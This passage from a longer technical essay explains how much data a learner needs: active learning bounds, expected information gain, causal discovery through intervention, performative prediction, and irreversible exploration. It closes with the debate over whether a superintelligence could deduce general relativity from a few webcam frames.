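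Smaller savings are still possible. Let $\nu$ be the error rate of the best candidate rule, and $\varepsilon$ how close to that rate the learner wants to come. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is: it is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a passive learner needs about

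$$N_{\text{passive}} \approx \frac{d\,\nu}{\varepsilon^2}$$

outcomes. Hanneke and Yang proved that an active learner needs at least about

$$\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \min\{s, 1/\varepsilon\}$$

They also found a method that comes close to this when the best possible rule is among the candidates, but left the case of arbitrary noise open.

In 2025 Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, settled the question. The main term in the number of outcomes an active learner needs is always smaller than the passive figure, by a factor proportional to $\nu$, whatever the set of candidate rules. Multiplying the passive figure by $\nu$ gives

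$$N_{\text{active}} \approx \frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

which matches the main term of the earlier lower bound.

For example, suppose $d$ is 10, the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, and the learner aims to come within 0.1 percentage points of that error rate. The passive learner needs about 1,000,000 outcomes and the active learner about 100,000. The other term in the lower bound adds at most 1,000.

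This tenfold saving stays the same however accurate the learner wants to be. Both learners need 100 times more outcomes to become ten times more accurate, whereas the noiseless search for a cut-off needed only three or four more tests. The result is consistent with Kääriäinen's example, where the best rule is wrong almost half the time, so the formulas differ by a factor of only about two.

The learner needs fewer queries partly because it doesn't waste them on cases where the outcome is nearly random. Hanneke and Yang's method estimates how much outcomes vary in different regions and avoids using too many queries on the noisiest ones. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes Hanneke's newer algorithm similarly, as isolating the high-variance regions as it runs.

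A learner can need even fewer labels if it is allowed to abstain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy set the penalty for abstaining slightly below the average penalty for guessing, for example at 0.49 of an error instead of 0.5. The learner then doesn't have to determine which way Kääriäinen's near coin toss leans, and exponential savings in labels return wherever the noiseless problem allows them. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, developed a computationally efficient version and extended the approach to neural networks. However, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's bound includes a fixed factor of $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the difference between the two penalties. With an abstention penalty of 0.49, this factor is 10,000, so the guarantee is better than the passive one only when the target accuracy is very high.

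### Expected information gain

These results count observations but do not give a general rule for picking the next one. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a rule in 1956: choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain. If $W$ is the unknown fact, $x$ an experiment and $y$ its possible results, then

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(W) - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,H(W \mid y, x)$$

$H$ is the learner's uncertainty in bits. When all possibilities are equally likely, $H$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. The gain is the mutual information between $W$ and a result the learner has not yet seen, which is the learner's current uncertainty about $W$ minus the uncertainty it expects to have after the experiment.

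Suppose a machine has one faulty part out of eight, all equally likely, so the uncertainty is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Checking one part finds the fault with probability 1/8, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise seven parts remain, with 2.81 bits. The expected remainder is $\frac{7}{8} \times 2.81 = 2.46$ bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits. Other tests compare as follows:

| Test | Expected gain |
|---|---|
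| Check one part, with no errors | 0.54 bits |
| Check four parts together, with no errors | 1 bit |
| Check four parts together, with a wrong result 20% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Toss a coin | 0 bits |

The coin toss shows why a learner should not simply pick the experiment whose result is hardest to predict. No experiment with two outcomes is less predictable than a fair coin toss, but the toss reveals nothing about the fault. The rule can also account for the resources each test uses, such as time. If the error-free four-part test takes twice as long as the one-part test, it gains 0.5 bits in the time the one-part test gains 0.54, so the two gain information at about the same rate.

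### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learner calculates expected gain from its own beliefs, so the rule can fail badly if those beliefs exclude the truth. Suppose the compound is harmful only at doses between 0.3 and 0.4, but the learner assumes there is a cut-off above which every dose is harmful. It tests 0.5, finds no harm, and concludes that the cut-off is higher. It then tests 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and finds no harm each time. By its own calculation, each test gains a full bit, the most that any yes-or-no test could. After ten tests it is sure that every dose below 0.999 is safe, although it has never tested a dose below 0.5.

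Ten random doses would have had a 65% chance of including at least one in the harmful range. A harmful result at 0.35 and a harmless one at 0.8 would also have shown the learner that its assumption was wrong. Thinking harder about how best to locate the cut-off would not have helped, because binary search was already the best method.

The learner can protect itself by making some tests at random or by considering more hypotheses. Nine evenly spaced tests would be sure to hit any harmful range at least 0.1 wide. But if the range could be of any width, the star number is infinite and the learner loses the exponential saving. Considering more hypotheses therefore makes the learner less likely to miss the truth, but it can also require more experiments.

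Kääriäinen showed that when the true rule is missing from a learner's candidates, the learner may need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes, even if every answer is correct and there are only two candidates. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy proved that, when noise is bounded but the true rule may be missing, exponential savings in the worst case require a finite star number and a limit on the number of cases on which any two candidate rules disagree. Many natural problems meet neither condition.

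### Total cost against serial time

Binary search needs few tests, but each test depends on the result of the one before. If every test of a dose takes a month, ten tests take ten months. A learner can finish sooner by running several tests at once. It could first test 31 evenly spaced doses, which divide the scale into 32 parts. The results show which part contains the cut-off, and a second round of 31 tests divides that part into 32 again. Since $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$, two rounds locate the cut-off as precisely as ten single tests.

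| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Time if each round takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 months |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 months |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 months |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 month |

Going from ten rounds to five halves the serial time and requires only five extra tests, while going from two rounds to one also halves it but requires 961 extra tests. With a single round, the learner has to choose every test before it sees any result, and it needs about as many tests as a passive learner would.

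For a fast thinker with slow experiments, the total time is roughly

$$T = r\,(t_{\text{experiment}} + t_{\text{thinking}})$$

where $r$ is the number of rounds. Suppose human researchers take a month to analyse each round and plan the next. Ten rounds then take them 20 months. An AI system that thinks instantly would need 10 months for the same ten rounds, so speed of thought alone only halves the time. To finish in two months it would have to run 62 tests in two rounds, which takes more laboratory space and more compound. People could use the same design and finish in four months.

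Kelly's objection about slow biology is therefore strongest when even one round takes years. If a drug's effects take 10 years to appear, two rounds take 20 years and no experimental design can finish in under 10, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the final result. Running tests in parallel also requires many copies of the target process. A laboratory can grow 31 cell cultures at once, but a central bank can't test 31 interest rates at once because it has only one economy.

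Noise and hidden narrow regions increase the total number of observations a learner needs more than they increase the time it spends on steps that must happen in sequence. A learner can make all 10,000 observations of a near coin toss at once, if it has enough copies to observe. It can also run the 999 tests it might need to find one dangerous gene variant in a single round, because a safe result for one variant doesn't help it choose which to test next.

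## Theory: what only intervention reveals, and processes that react to it

A learner that chooses its observations well may need far fewer of them, but some facts stay hidden no matter how many it makes or how well it chooses them. Someone has to act on the process to find these facts. The simplest example is which of two things causes the other.

### Two models, one set of data

Suppose a survey measures how much people exercise, $X$, and how well they sleep, $Y$, on scales that give each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Perhaps exercise improves sleep:

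$$Y = 0.8X + \text{noise}$$

Or perhaps people who sleep well have more energy to exercise:

$$X = 0.8Y + \text{noise}$$

In each model the noise follows a bell curve and is independent of the cause. The noise has a variance of 0.36 and the cause contributes $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the effect has a variance of 1. Both models then predict the same data, two bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and would fit a survey of a billion people equally well.

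The models give different predictions for what happens if somebody makes people exercise more. If exercise drives sleep, setting $X$ to 2 moves the mean of $Y$ to 1.6. If sleep drives exercise, setting $X$ to 2 only overrides the usual causes of exercise, and the mean of $Y$ stays at 0. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this mean as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X=2)]$, to distinguish it from $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=2]$, the mean sleep of people who happen to exercise that much, which is 1.6 in both models.

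If an experiment finds an effect of 0, sleep might still drive exercise, or something the survey left out, such as an easy job, might improve both. Telling these apart takes another experiment that changes how well people sleep and checks whether they exercise more.

A lack of correlation can mislead too. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that half the patients take. Half of those who take it recover, and so do half of those who don't. The figures would look like this if the drug did nothing, but also if a quarter of all patients needed the drug to recover and their doctors never gave it to them. In the second case, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

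### What more variables reveal

Data on a third variable sometimes reveals the direction of causation. Suppose rain and burst pipes both make a road wet, and neither affects the other. Knowing whether it rained then doesn't help predict whether a pipe burst, unless the road is known to be wet. If the road is wet and it hasn't rained, a pipe has probably burst. If there are no hidden causes or feedback loops, this pattern identifies the wet road as a common effect, so a learner can work out the direction from observation alone.

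Chains are less informative. If rain wets roads and wet roads cause accidents, rain gives no further information about accidents once we know whether the roads are wet. The data would show the same pattern if accidents wetted roads and wet roads caused rain, or if wet roads caused both rain and accidents.

Causal graphs that imply the same patterns of this kind are Markov equivalent. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) explain in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that, without further assumptions, even a perfect method can identify only the equivalence class of the true graph. How much this matters depends on how many graphs the class contains.

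Jahn and colleagues prove that Markov equivalence classes of sparse graphs are typically huge, and they expect useful real-world graphs to be sparse. Averaged over all possible graphs, classes are much smaller. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) counted the classes for up to ten variables and found that the ratio of classes to graphs approaches about 0.267, or fewer than four graphs per class. Classes with a single graph were the most common. But this average counts every possible graph equally, and most possible graphs are dense, with links between about half of all pairs of variables.

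This is because a learner can't tell which way a link between two variables points if neither has any other cause. Sparse graphs contain many such pairs, and each link can point either way without affecting the others. Twenty separate pairs give $2^{20}$, or about a million, graphs that fit the same data. Jahn and colleagues also prove that the average class grows exponentially with the number of variables if there may be hidden causes or feedback loops.

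### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general theorem. They describe a process by a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the outside influences. They sort questions about the process into three layers. "Seeing" covers what one variable indicates about another, "doing" covers what would happen if somebody set a variable, and "imagining" covers what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

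Their causal hierarchy theorem establishes that, for almost every model, the answers in one layer do not determine the answers in the layer above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, since for every process there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. More computing or more data of the same kind does not change this.

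*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) calculates how much information can be missing from observations. For example, suppose a master switch controls ten upper lamps and ten lower lamps. Each upper lamp copies the switch. Each lower lamp lights only if the switch is on and every upper lamp wired to it is lit. An observer always sees all the lamps on or all of them off. There are 100 possible wires between upper and lower lamps, so $2^{100}$ different wirings fit the observations. If the wiring is random, a learner that only watches has at most a one in $2^{100}$ chance of identifying it, however long it watches. But forcing one upper lamp off while the switch is on turns off every lower lamp wired to it, so ten experiments, one for each upper lamp, reveal the whole wiring.

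This example is extreme because the lamps never vary separately. Emadi also proves that the gap shrinks to a constant number of bits for a learner that already knows which variables act directly on which, if every combination of values sometimes occurs and the variables' noises are independent. In the survey, a learner that knew that exercise affects sleep, with no feedback or hidden causes, could get the 1.6 directly from the data.

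So the theorem allows a learner to learn about causes from observation if it brings some causal knowledge of its own. Bareinboim and colleagues add that a learner that knows a system's equations, as in Newtonian physics, can calculate the effect of any intervention. This is one reason software is easier to learn about than medicine. An AI system that has a program's source code can read the program's mechanism directly, but nobody has a comparable description of a cell.

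### How many experiments it takes

A learner that needs to intervene may not need many experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count how many it takes to find every causal link among $N$ variables. In these experiments the learner randomises some variables, setting them by chance so that their usual causes no longer affect them.

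Suppose the learner randomises variable A and leaves variable B alone. If B still depends directly on A, then A affects B. If it doesn't, either B affects A or the two have no direct link, and observing both without randomising either shows which is true. Each pair of variables therefore needs one experiment that randomises exactly one of them and one observation that randomises neither.

A single experiment can test many pairs. Suppose each of 1,024 variables has a different ten-digit binary number. Experiment 1 randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, experiment 2 randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one and not the other. Ten experiments cover every pair, and a final round with no intervention makes eleven. In general, $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments are enough for $N$ variables,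 and when $N$ is a power of 2, the worst case requires that many.

A learner that can randomise only one variable at a time may need $N-1$ experiments. If it can randomise up to $k$ at a time, where $k$ is less than half of $N$, the number is

$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$$

For 1,024 variables this gives:

| Variables randomised at once | Experiments in the worst case |
|---|---|
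| 1 | 1,023 |
| Up to 16 | 191 |
| Up to 128 | 35 |
| Any number | 11 |

The eleven experiments also take little serial time, because the learner can choose them all in advance and a laboratory with enough copies of the process could run them in one round. The experiment with no intervention may not require new work, because old observational records might supply its data.

Real laboratories may need many more than eleven experiments, however, because randomising 512 genes at once could kill the cell. The theorem also assumes that each experiment reveals exactly which variables depend on which, though in practice this may take thousands of samples. And it assumes no hidden causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the learner sees.

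Other results improve on the worst case. If the learner picks its experiments partly at random, the expected number falls to the order of $\log \log N$, according to *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery*. Leaving out constants, that is about 3.3 for a thousand variables and 4.3 for a million. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies a more limited case, in which the learner intervenes on single variables picked at random and there may be hidden causes. In large, dense random graphs, the share of links whose direction the learner gets wrong shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker for sparse graphs, where the error stays close to its average but that average need not shrink.

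### Hidden causes and feedback

Suppose exercise improves sleep, but an easy job also leads people to exercise more and sleep better. A survey would then overstate the benefit of exercise. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) describes a "do-see" test for this problem. Here, the test would compare the sleep of people who happen to exercise a certain amount with the sleep of people made to exercise that amount. If exercise affects sleep and these are the only two variables measured, the results match if and only if no hidden cause affects both.

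Checking every pair of variables this way takes on the order of $n^2$ experiments for $n$ variables. Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim, in *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables*, reduce this to the order of

$$d\log^2 n + d^2 \log n$$

where $d$ is the largest number of direct links that any variable has. With 1,024 variables and at most three links each, that is about 390 experiments against about a million, ignoring constants. Hidden causes therefore make experiments more numerous, but not hopelessly so if the graph is sparse.

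Feedback is harder to deal with. The genes that run the body's daily clock, for example, regulate one another in loops. Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, consider groups of variables in which each affects all the others, directly or through intermediate steps. If the largest group has 50 variables, the worst case takes at least 50 experiments, so the logarithmic saving is lost within the loop. At least one of those experiments has to intervene on 49 variables at once.

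Some systems have both feedback and hidden causes. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) gives a climate example. Global warming thaws permafrost, which releases more greenhouse gases, and other environmental factors may affect both the warming and the thaw. The paper's design finds every direct link in such a system, and every hidden common cause except those shared by two variables that act directly on each other. But it requires interventions that nobody can carry out on the Earth's climate as a whole.

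### Learning about causes without new experiments

A learner may not need to run an experiment if one has already happened by chance. Suppose a city has too few free gym passes and allots them by lottery. Winners exercise more than losers, and the draw doesn't depend on how well anyone sleeps. If winning raises average exercise by 0.5 and exercise drives sleep as in the first model, average sleep rises by 0.4. If sleep drives exercise instead, average sleep stays the same. Such natural experiments let the learner work out the effect of an intervention from existing records. But the learner can't choose what gets randomized, and records of a gym-pass lottery won't help it predict the effects of a new drug.

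The shape of the noise can also give the direction away. The two models of exercise and sleep matched perfectly only because their noise followed a bell curve. Suppose instead that $X$ is always 1 or $-1$ and the noise in $Y = 0.8X + \text{noise}$ is always 0.6 or $-0.6$, with equal chances. The variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.8, but only four cases can occur:

| $X$ | $Y$ | Left over if $X$ drives $Y$: $Y - 0.8X$ | Left over if $Y$ drives $X$: $X - 0.8Y$ |
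|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.84 |
| −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.12 |

In the true direction, the leftover part is 0.6 or $-0.6$ whatever $X$ is, as independent noise should be. In the false direction, it is large when $Y$ is near zero and small when $Y$ is far from zero. A learner that assumes a straight-line effect with independent noise can therefore tell that $X$ causes $Y$.

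Xu and Zhang warn that methods like this are only as reliable as their assumptions. A hidden variable could produce the same four cases without exercise or sleep affecting the other. Noise made up of many small influences also tends towards a bell curve, which makes the method uninformative. When there are loops, experiments are still needed, though few may be enough. In tests on simulated networks of this type, *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) came close to the smallest number of interventions that could break every loop.

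A third source is the written record of other people's experiments. Clinical trial and laboratory reports are passive data for the system that reads them, but they contain the results of interventions. If one trial made people exercise and reported how they slept, a system that reads the report can choose between the two models without running its own trial. *DODO* (2025) describes methods that pool ordinary observations with records from many interventions. Some of these methods work even when nobody noted which variables the experimenters changed. Whether a system can also learn how to experiment from such records is a separate question.

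Step 2 of the limiting argument therefore needs a correction. To learn what an action does, a system needs either contact with the process in which somebody or something acted or knowledge of that process's mechanism, but the contact need not be its own. It might learn a lot from humanity's past experiments on subjects that people have studied closely.

Treatment records can be less useful than trial records. Doctors tend to give strong drugs to very sick patients, so a hospital's files may make a good drug look deadly. Pooling records from many hospitals doesn't necessarily fix this. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves, for its model of health records from several sites, that the data can fail to separate the patients' biology from the way each site cares for them. When that happens, the data also can't show what changing the biology would do.

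### Processes that react to forecasts

Some processes change in response to a forecast as well as to direct action. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely. A forecast of heavy traffic can instead make congestion less likely, because drivers avoid the road.

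Suppose a firm publishes a forecast of a toy's weekly sales, in thousands, and shops order and display more of the toy when the forecast is high:

$$\text{sales} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{published forecast}$$

Sales were 20 a week before the firm published any forecasts. The firm learns from those records and forecasts 20. The shops react, and sales rise to 30. The firm retrains on the new data and forecasts 30, and sales rise to 35. The next forecasts are 35 and 37.5, and they converge to 40, where the forecast equals the resulting sales: $20 + 0.5 \times 40 = 40$.

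The old archive could not have revealed the 0.5, because it contains no weeks with a forecast. It would look the same whatever the effect of forecasts was:

| Effect of the forecast | Sales in the old archive | Where repeated forecasts settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 20 | About 13.3 |
| 1.5 | 20 | Nowhere; each is higher than the last |

Neither more thought about the archive nor a longer archive would help. Publishing a forecast is an intervention, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. Unless the firm has evidence from similar products, it has to publish to find out what effect publishing has.

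The firm may not have to publish often. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two rounds of retraining are enough in this kind of model. The forecasts rose by 10, from 20 to 30, and then by 5, to 35. The ratio of the rises, 5/10, is the missing 0.5. The firm can then calculate the fixed part of sales, $30 - 0.5 \times 20 = 20$, and go straight to $20/(1-0.5) = 40$.

This shortcut fails if the market changes for other reasons between rounds. Suppose the fixed part of sales rises from 20 to 23. Second-round sales are then 38 instead of 35, so the firm calculates an effect of $8/10 = 0.8$ and forecasts 70, when the correct forecast is now 46. To separate its own influence from the drift, the firm needs more data or an assumption about how the market drifts. It could send different forecasts to different regions in the same week, which would also save serial time, but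 this works only if shops in one region don't react to forecasts in another.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if outcomes react weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the toy example, it settles only if the effect is between $-1$ and 1. Hardt shows that a penalty on large forecasts can make retraining settle even when the effect is stronger, but the resulting forecasts need not be accurate. With an effect of 1.5 and a penalty of 3, the forecast settles at 8 while sales are 32. Such forecasts could still be useful for ranking toys if all the toys' sales react to forecasts in the same way, because each forecast would then be proportional to the fixed part of that toy's sales.

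An accurate, settled forecast doesn't always have the smallest error, either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, a forecast of 75% heads makes the true chance 75%, so the forecast is exactly right. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance to only about 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A forecaster that minimised its error would therefore exaggerate, making the outcome more predictable.

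Records of past forecasts help only if the forecasts varied in the right way. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) considers data that includes each person's details, the forecast and the outcome. If a lender always calculated its forecast from income by the same formula, everyone with a given income got the same forecast, so we can't use the records to separate the effect of a low income from the effect of a bad forecast.

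Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions, any of which can make the records sufficient. The first is that the forecasts include some randomness. The second is that the forecasting model is much more complicated than the real effect of income, so that the two can be told apart in the data. The third is that the lender gives only a few grades, so that people with almost the same income can fall on either side of a boundary and get different forecasts. Comparing these people comes close to a natural experiment. All three conditions help only if someone kept the forecasts, and many organisations don't keep them.

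### Exploration that cannot be undone

If a forecast misses, the firm can publish another next week, but some interventions allow no second attempt because they kill the patient, destroy the equipment or end the learner's access to the process. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always return to any earlier state, as it can in a computer game. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens without this assumption.

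The agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1, with no restarts. It is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it then is. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as the trap allows. The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to almost perfect rewards forever.

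The proof starts with something the agent has tried only a limited number of times, such as pressing a certain button. However bad the results so far, they are consistent with a world in which one more press brings perfect rewards forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that world too, so it can't stop pressing. The same reasoning applies to every course of action a program could carry out, so the agent keeps trying each one as long as the situation that allows it keeps coming up.

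If one of those things destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent's chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. It can escape eventual destruction only if it becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because in the real world it has probably lost many other abilities as well. So, with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. A weaker kind of optimality, which requires good performance only on average over time, leads to almost the same result.

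The theorem gives no date, and nobody has built an agent that is optimal in every computable environment. In practice, it means that a learner in a dangerous world has to leave some questions open. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he never strictly ruled it out.

An agent that weighs risks sensibly will often make the same choice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing now but might give 1 from some unknown time onwards. Early on, trying the uncertain action is worth giving up the 0.5. After it fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and the agent does better by never trying it again. By stopping, the agent gives up the guarantee of optimality and may miss a reward that was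 coming.

Cohen and colleagues list several existing remedies. An agent can penalise risk, for example by avoiding actions whose rewards vary widely. It can take only actions it can probably reverse. It can explore in a simulator, as developers of driving systems do, although the simulator may leave out the danger that matters. Or it can copy an expert and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

Cohen and colleagues propose an idealised agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploring to a mentor. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its need for the mentor falls to zero, provided it gives little weight to the very distant future. In a small simulated world with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

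The mentor does not have to be good at the task, but people have to trust it not to do anything disastrous. If the mentor is a person, Mentee can explore only as fast as that person acts and is not guaranteed to find anything the person would never try.

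## Thought experiments and tests with old data

A very capable learner could get more out of the same data than people do, but the theorems don't show how much more. Other evidence comes from a long-running argument about what an ideal mind could work out from three frames of video, and from attempts to make AI repeat old discoveries using only the records people had at the time.

### The falling apple

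In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the average IQ on Earth is 140. One night the stars start to brighten or dim, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as a string of bits. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, leaving them with 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

The researchers begin by comparing the message with itself. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, and the message roughly repeats from bit 16,385 onwards. This suggests a grid with 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell. But neighbours in a row resemble each other more than neighbours in a column do, which is unexpected in an ordinary flat picture. To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers show new students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. After years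 of work, the two remaining theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are decisive evidence against the automaton theories. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He says that a superintelligence that reasons by Bayes' rule and watches through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. It would be directly considering Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, though it might rank Newton's older theory higher. It might guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

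Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can deduce. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit still allows a great deal to be deduced from little data. Solomonoff's predictor assigns a starting weight of about $2^{-8000}$ to a theory that takes 8,000 bits to write down, so 8,000 perfectly informative bits could in principle single it out. A webcam picture can contain millions of bits.

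But observation matters more in the story than its moral suggests. The planet's whole population thinks for years, but decides between the two theories only after receiving about two minutes of new data. Later the people read the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments, and they finally gain power by sending instructions to the aliens' laboratories.

### What three frames show

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The essay grants that the AI can work out how the picture file encodes an image, and then goes through the frames.

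The first frame rules out every world that could not have produced it. In the second, the apple may have turned slightly. Marks near its centre have then moved more than marks near its edge, some have vanished on one side, and new ones have appeared on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame makes it possible to estimate acceleration. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the apple's positions and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames, then

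$$a \approx \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, a difference a webcam can show. But some constant acceleration will fit any three positions, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least four frames. The AI also doesn't know the size of the apple or the length of $\Delta t$, so it can measure the acceleration only in pixels per frame squared.

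After a few more frames, the AI has little left to learn from the fall. titotal asks what frame 21 would add to the first 20.

Many different laws would produce the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might simply speed up downwards unless something stops them. If masses do attract each other, the force might weaken with the square of the distance, as in Newton's theory, or with the cube, or not at all. To choose between these, the AI would need to measure how gravity changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface, gravity strengthens by about three parts in ten million under Newton's law and about five under a cube law. A webcam can't detect either change.

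An AI that prefers simple explanations is even less likely to arrive at Newton's theory of gravity. Two apples in the same video fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract. To explain the video with Newton's theory, the AI has to suppose that something off-screen is about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away.

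The apples do attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times too small, but this does not affect the argument.) If a pixel covers a millimetre, the apple moves about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than gravity from the other apple does. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not help, because two apples close together change the flow of air around them, and that could push them together as gravity would. Henry Cavendish measured the force between two masses in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

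General relativity is even further out of reach. titotal points to two observations that favoured it over Newton's theory, neither of which appears in a video of an apple: a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, and the bending of starlight near the sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

In the essay, titotal shows a picture of an apple and one of grass, and asks readers to think about how an AI might deduce general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

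### How much of the claim survives

titotal argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. On titotal's reading, the superintelligence would rank Newtonian gravity near the top after three frames and give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame each of an apple and some grass. Yudkowsky's sentence requires only that it consider general relativity.

Readers of the essay also objected that real pictures contain much more than a falling object. Shadows show where the light comes from, drops of water bend it, and colours carry traces of its spectrum. Einstein came to relativity partly through the theory of light, so light might be a better route to it than the fall. But a webcam reduces the spectrum at each point to three numbers, using filters the AI knows nothing about, and ordinary cameras rarely capture the fine details that physicists used. The AI might learn some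 optics from the light in a picture, but probably not enough to reach relativity.

Another objection is that the laws of physics are short. The central equation of general relativity fits on one line:

$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side of Einstein's field equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. One reader guessed that such a theory takes less than a kilobyte to specify, while a picture contains megabytes of data. The theory is slow to calculate with, but Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length, not its running time. But a program that predicts the pixels must also describe the camera, the apple and the planet. That description is much longer than the laws, and most of the picture's bits would be needed to determine it.

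Bayes' rule shows what the frames can contribute. For general relativity (GR) and Newton's theory (N), given the frames $D$,

$$\frac{P(\text{GR} \mid D)}{P(\text{N} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{GR})}{P(D \mid \text{N})} \times \frac{P(\text{GR})}{P(\text{N})}$$

If both theories predict the same pixels, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds after the video are the same as before. Further thought about the frames cannot change this, by the data processing inequality.

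The literal claim probably holds, because a mind with enough computing power could list every short theory, including general relativity, before it saw any frames. But the video would give it almost no reason to rely on general relativity over Newton's theory or many others.

Some readers suggested that the mere existence of the picture could be evidence for modern physics. Perhaps few sets of laws allow apples, cameras and people who build AI, and purely Newtonian laws are not among them. To use this evidence, though, the AI would have to calculate which laws lead to life, which may take more computing than any physical machine could do. It would also have to rule out that the picture came from a graphics program.

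titotal agrees that an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. Three frames are a poor test of that, but a library of old physics books might be a good one.

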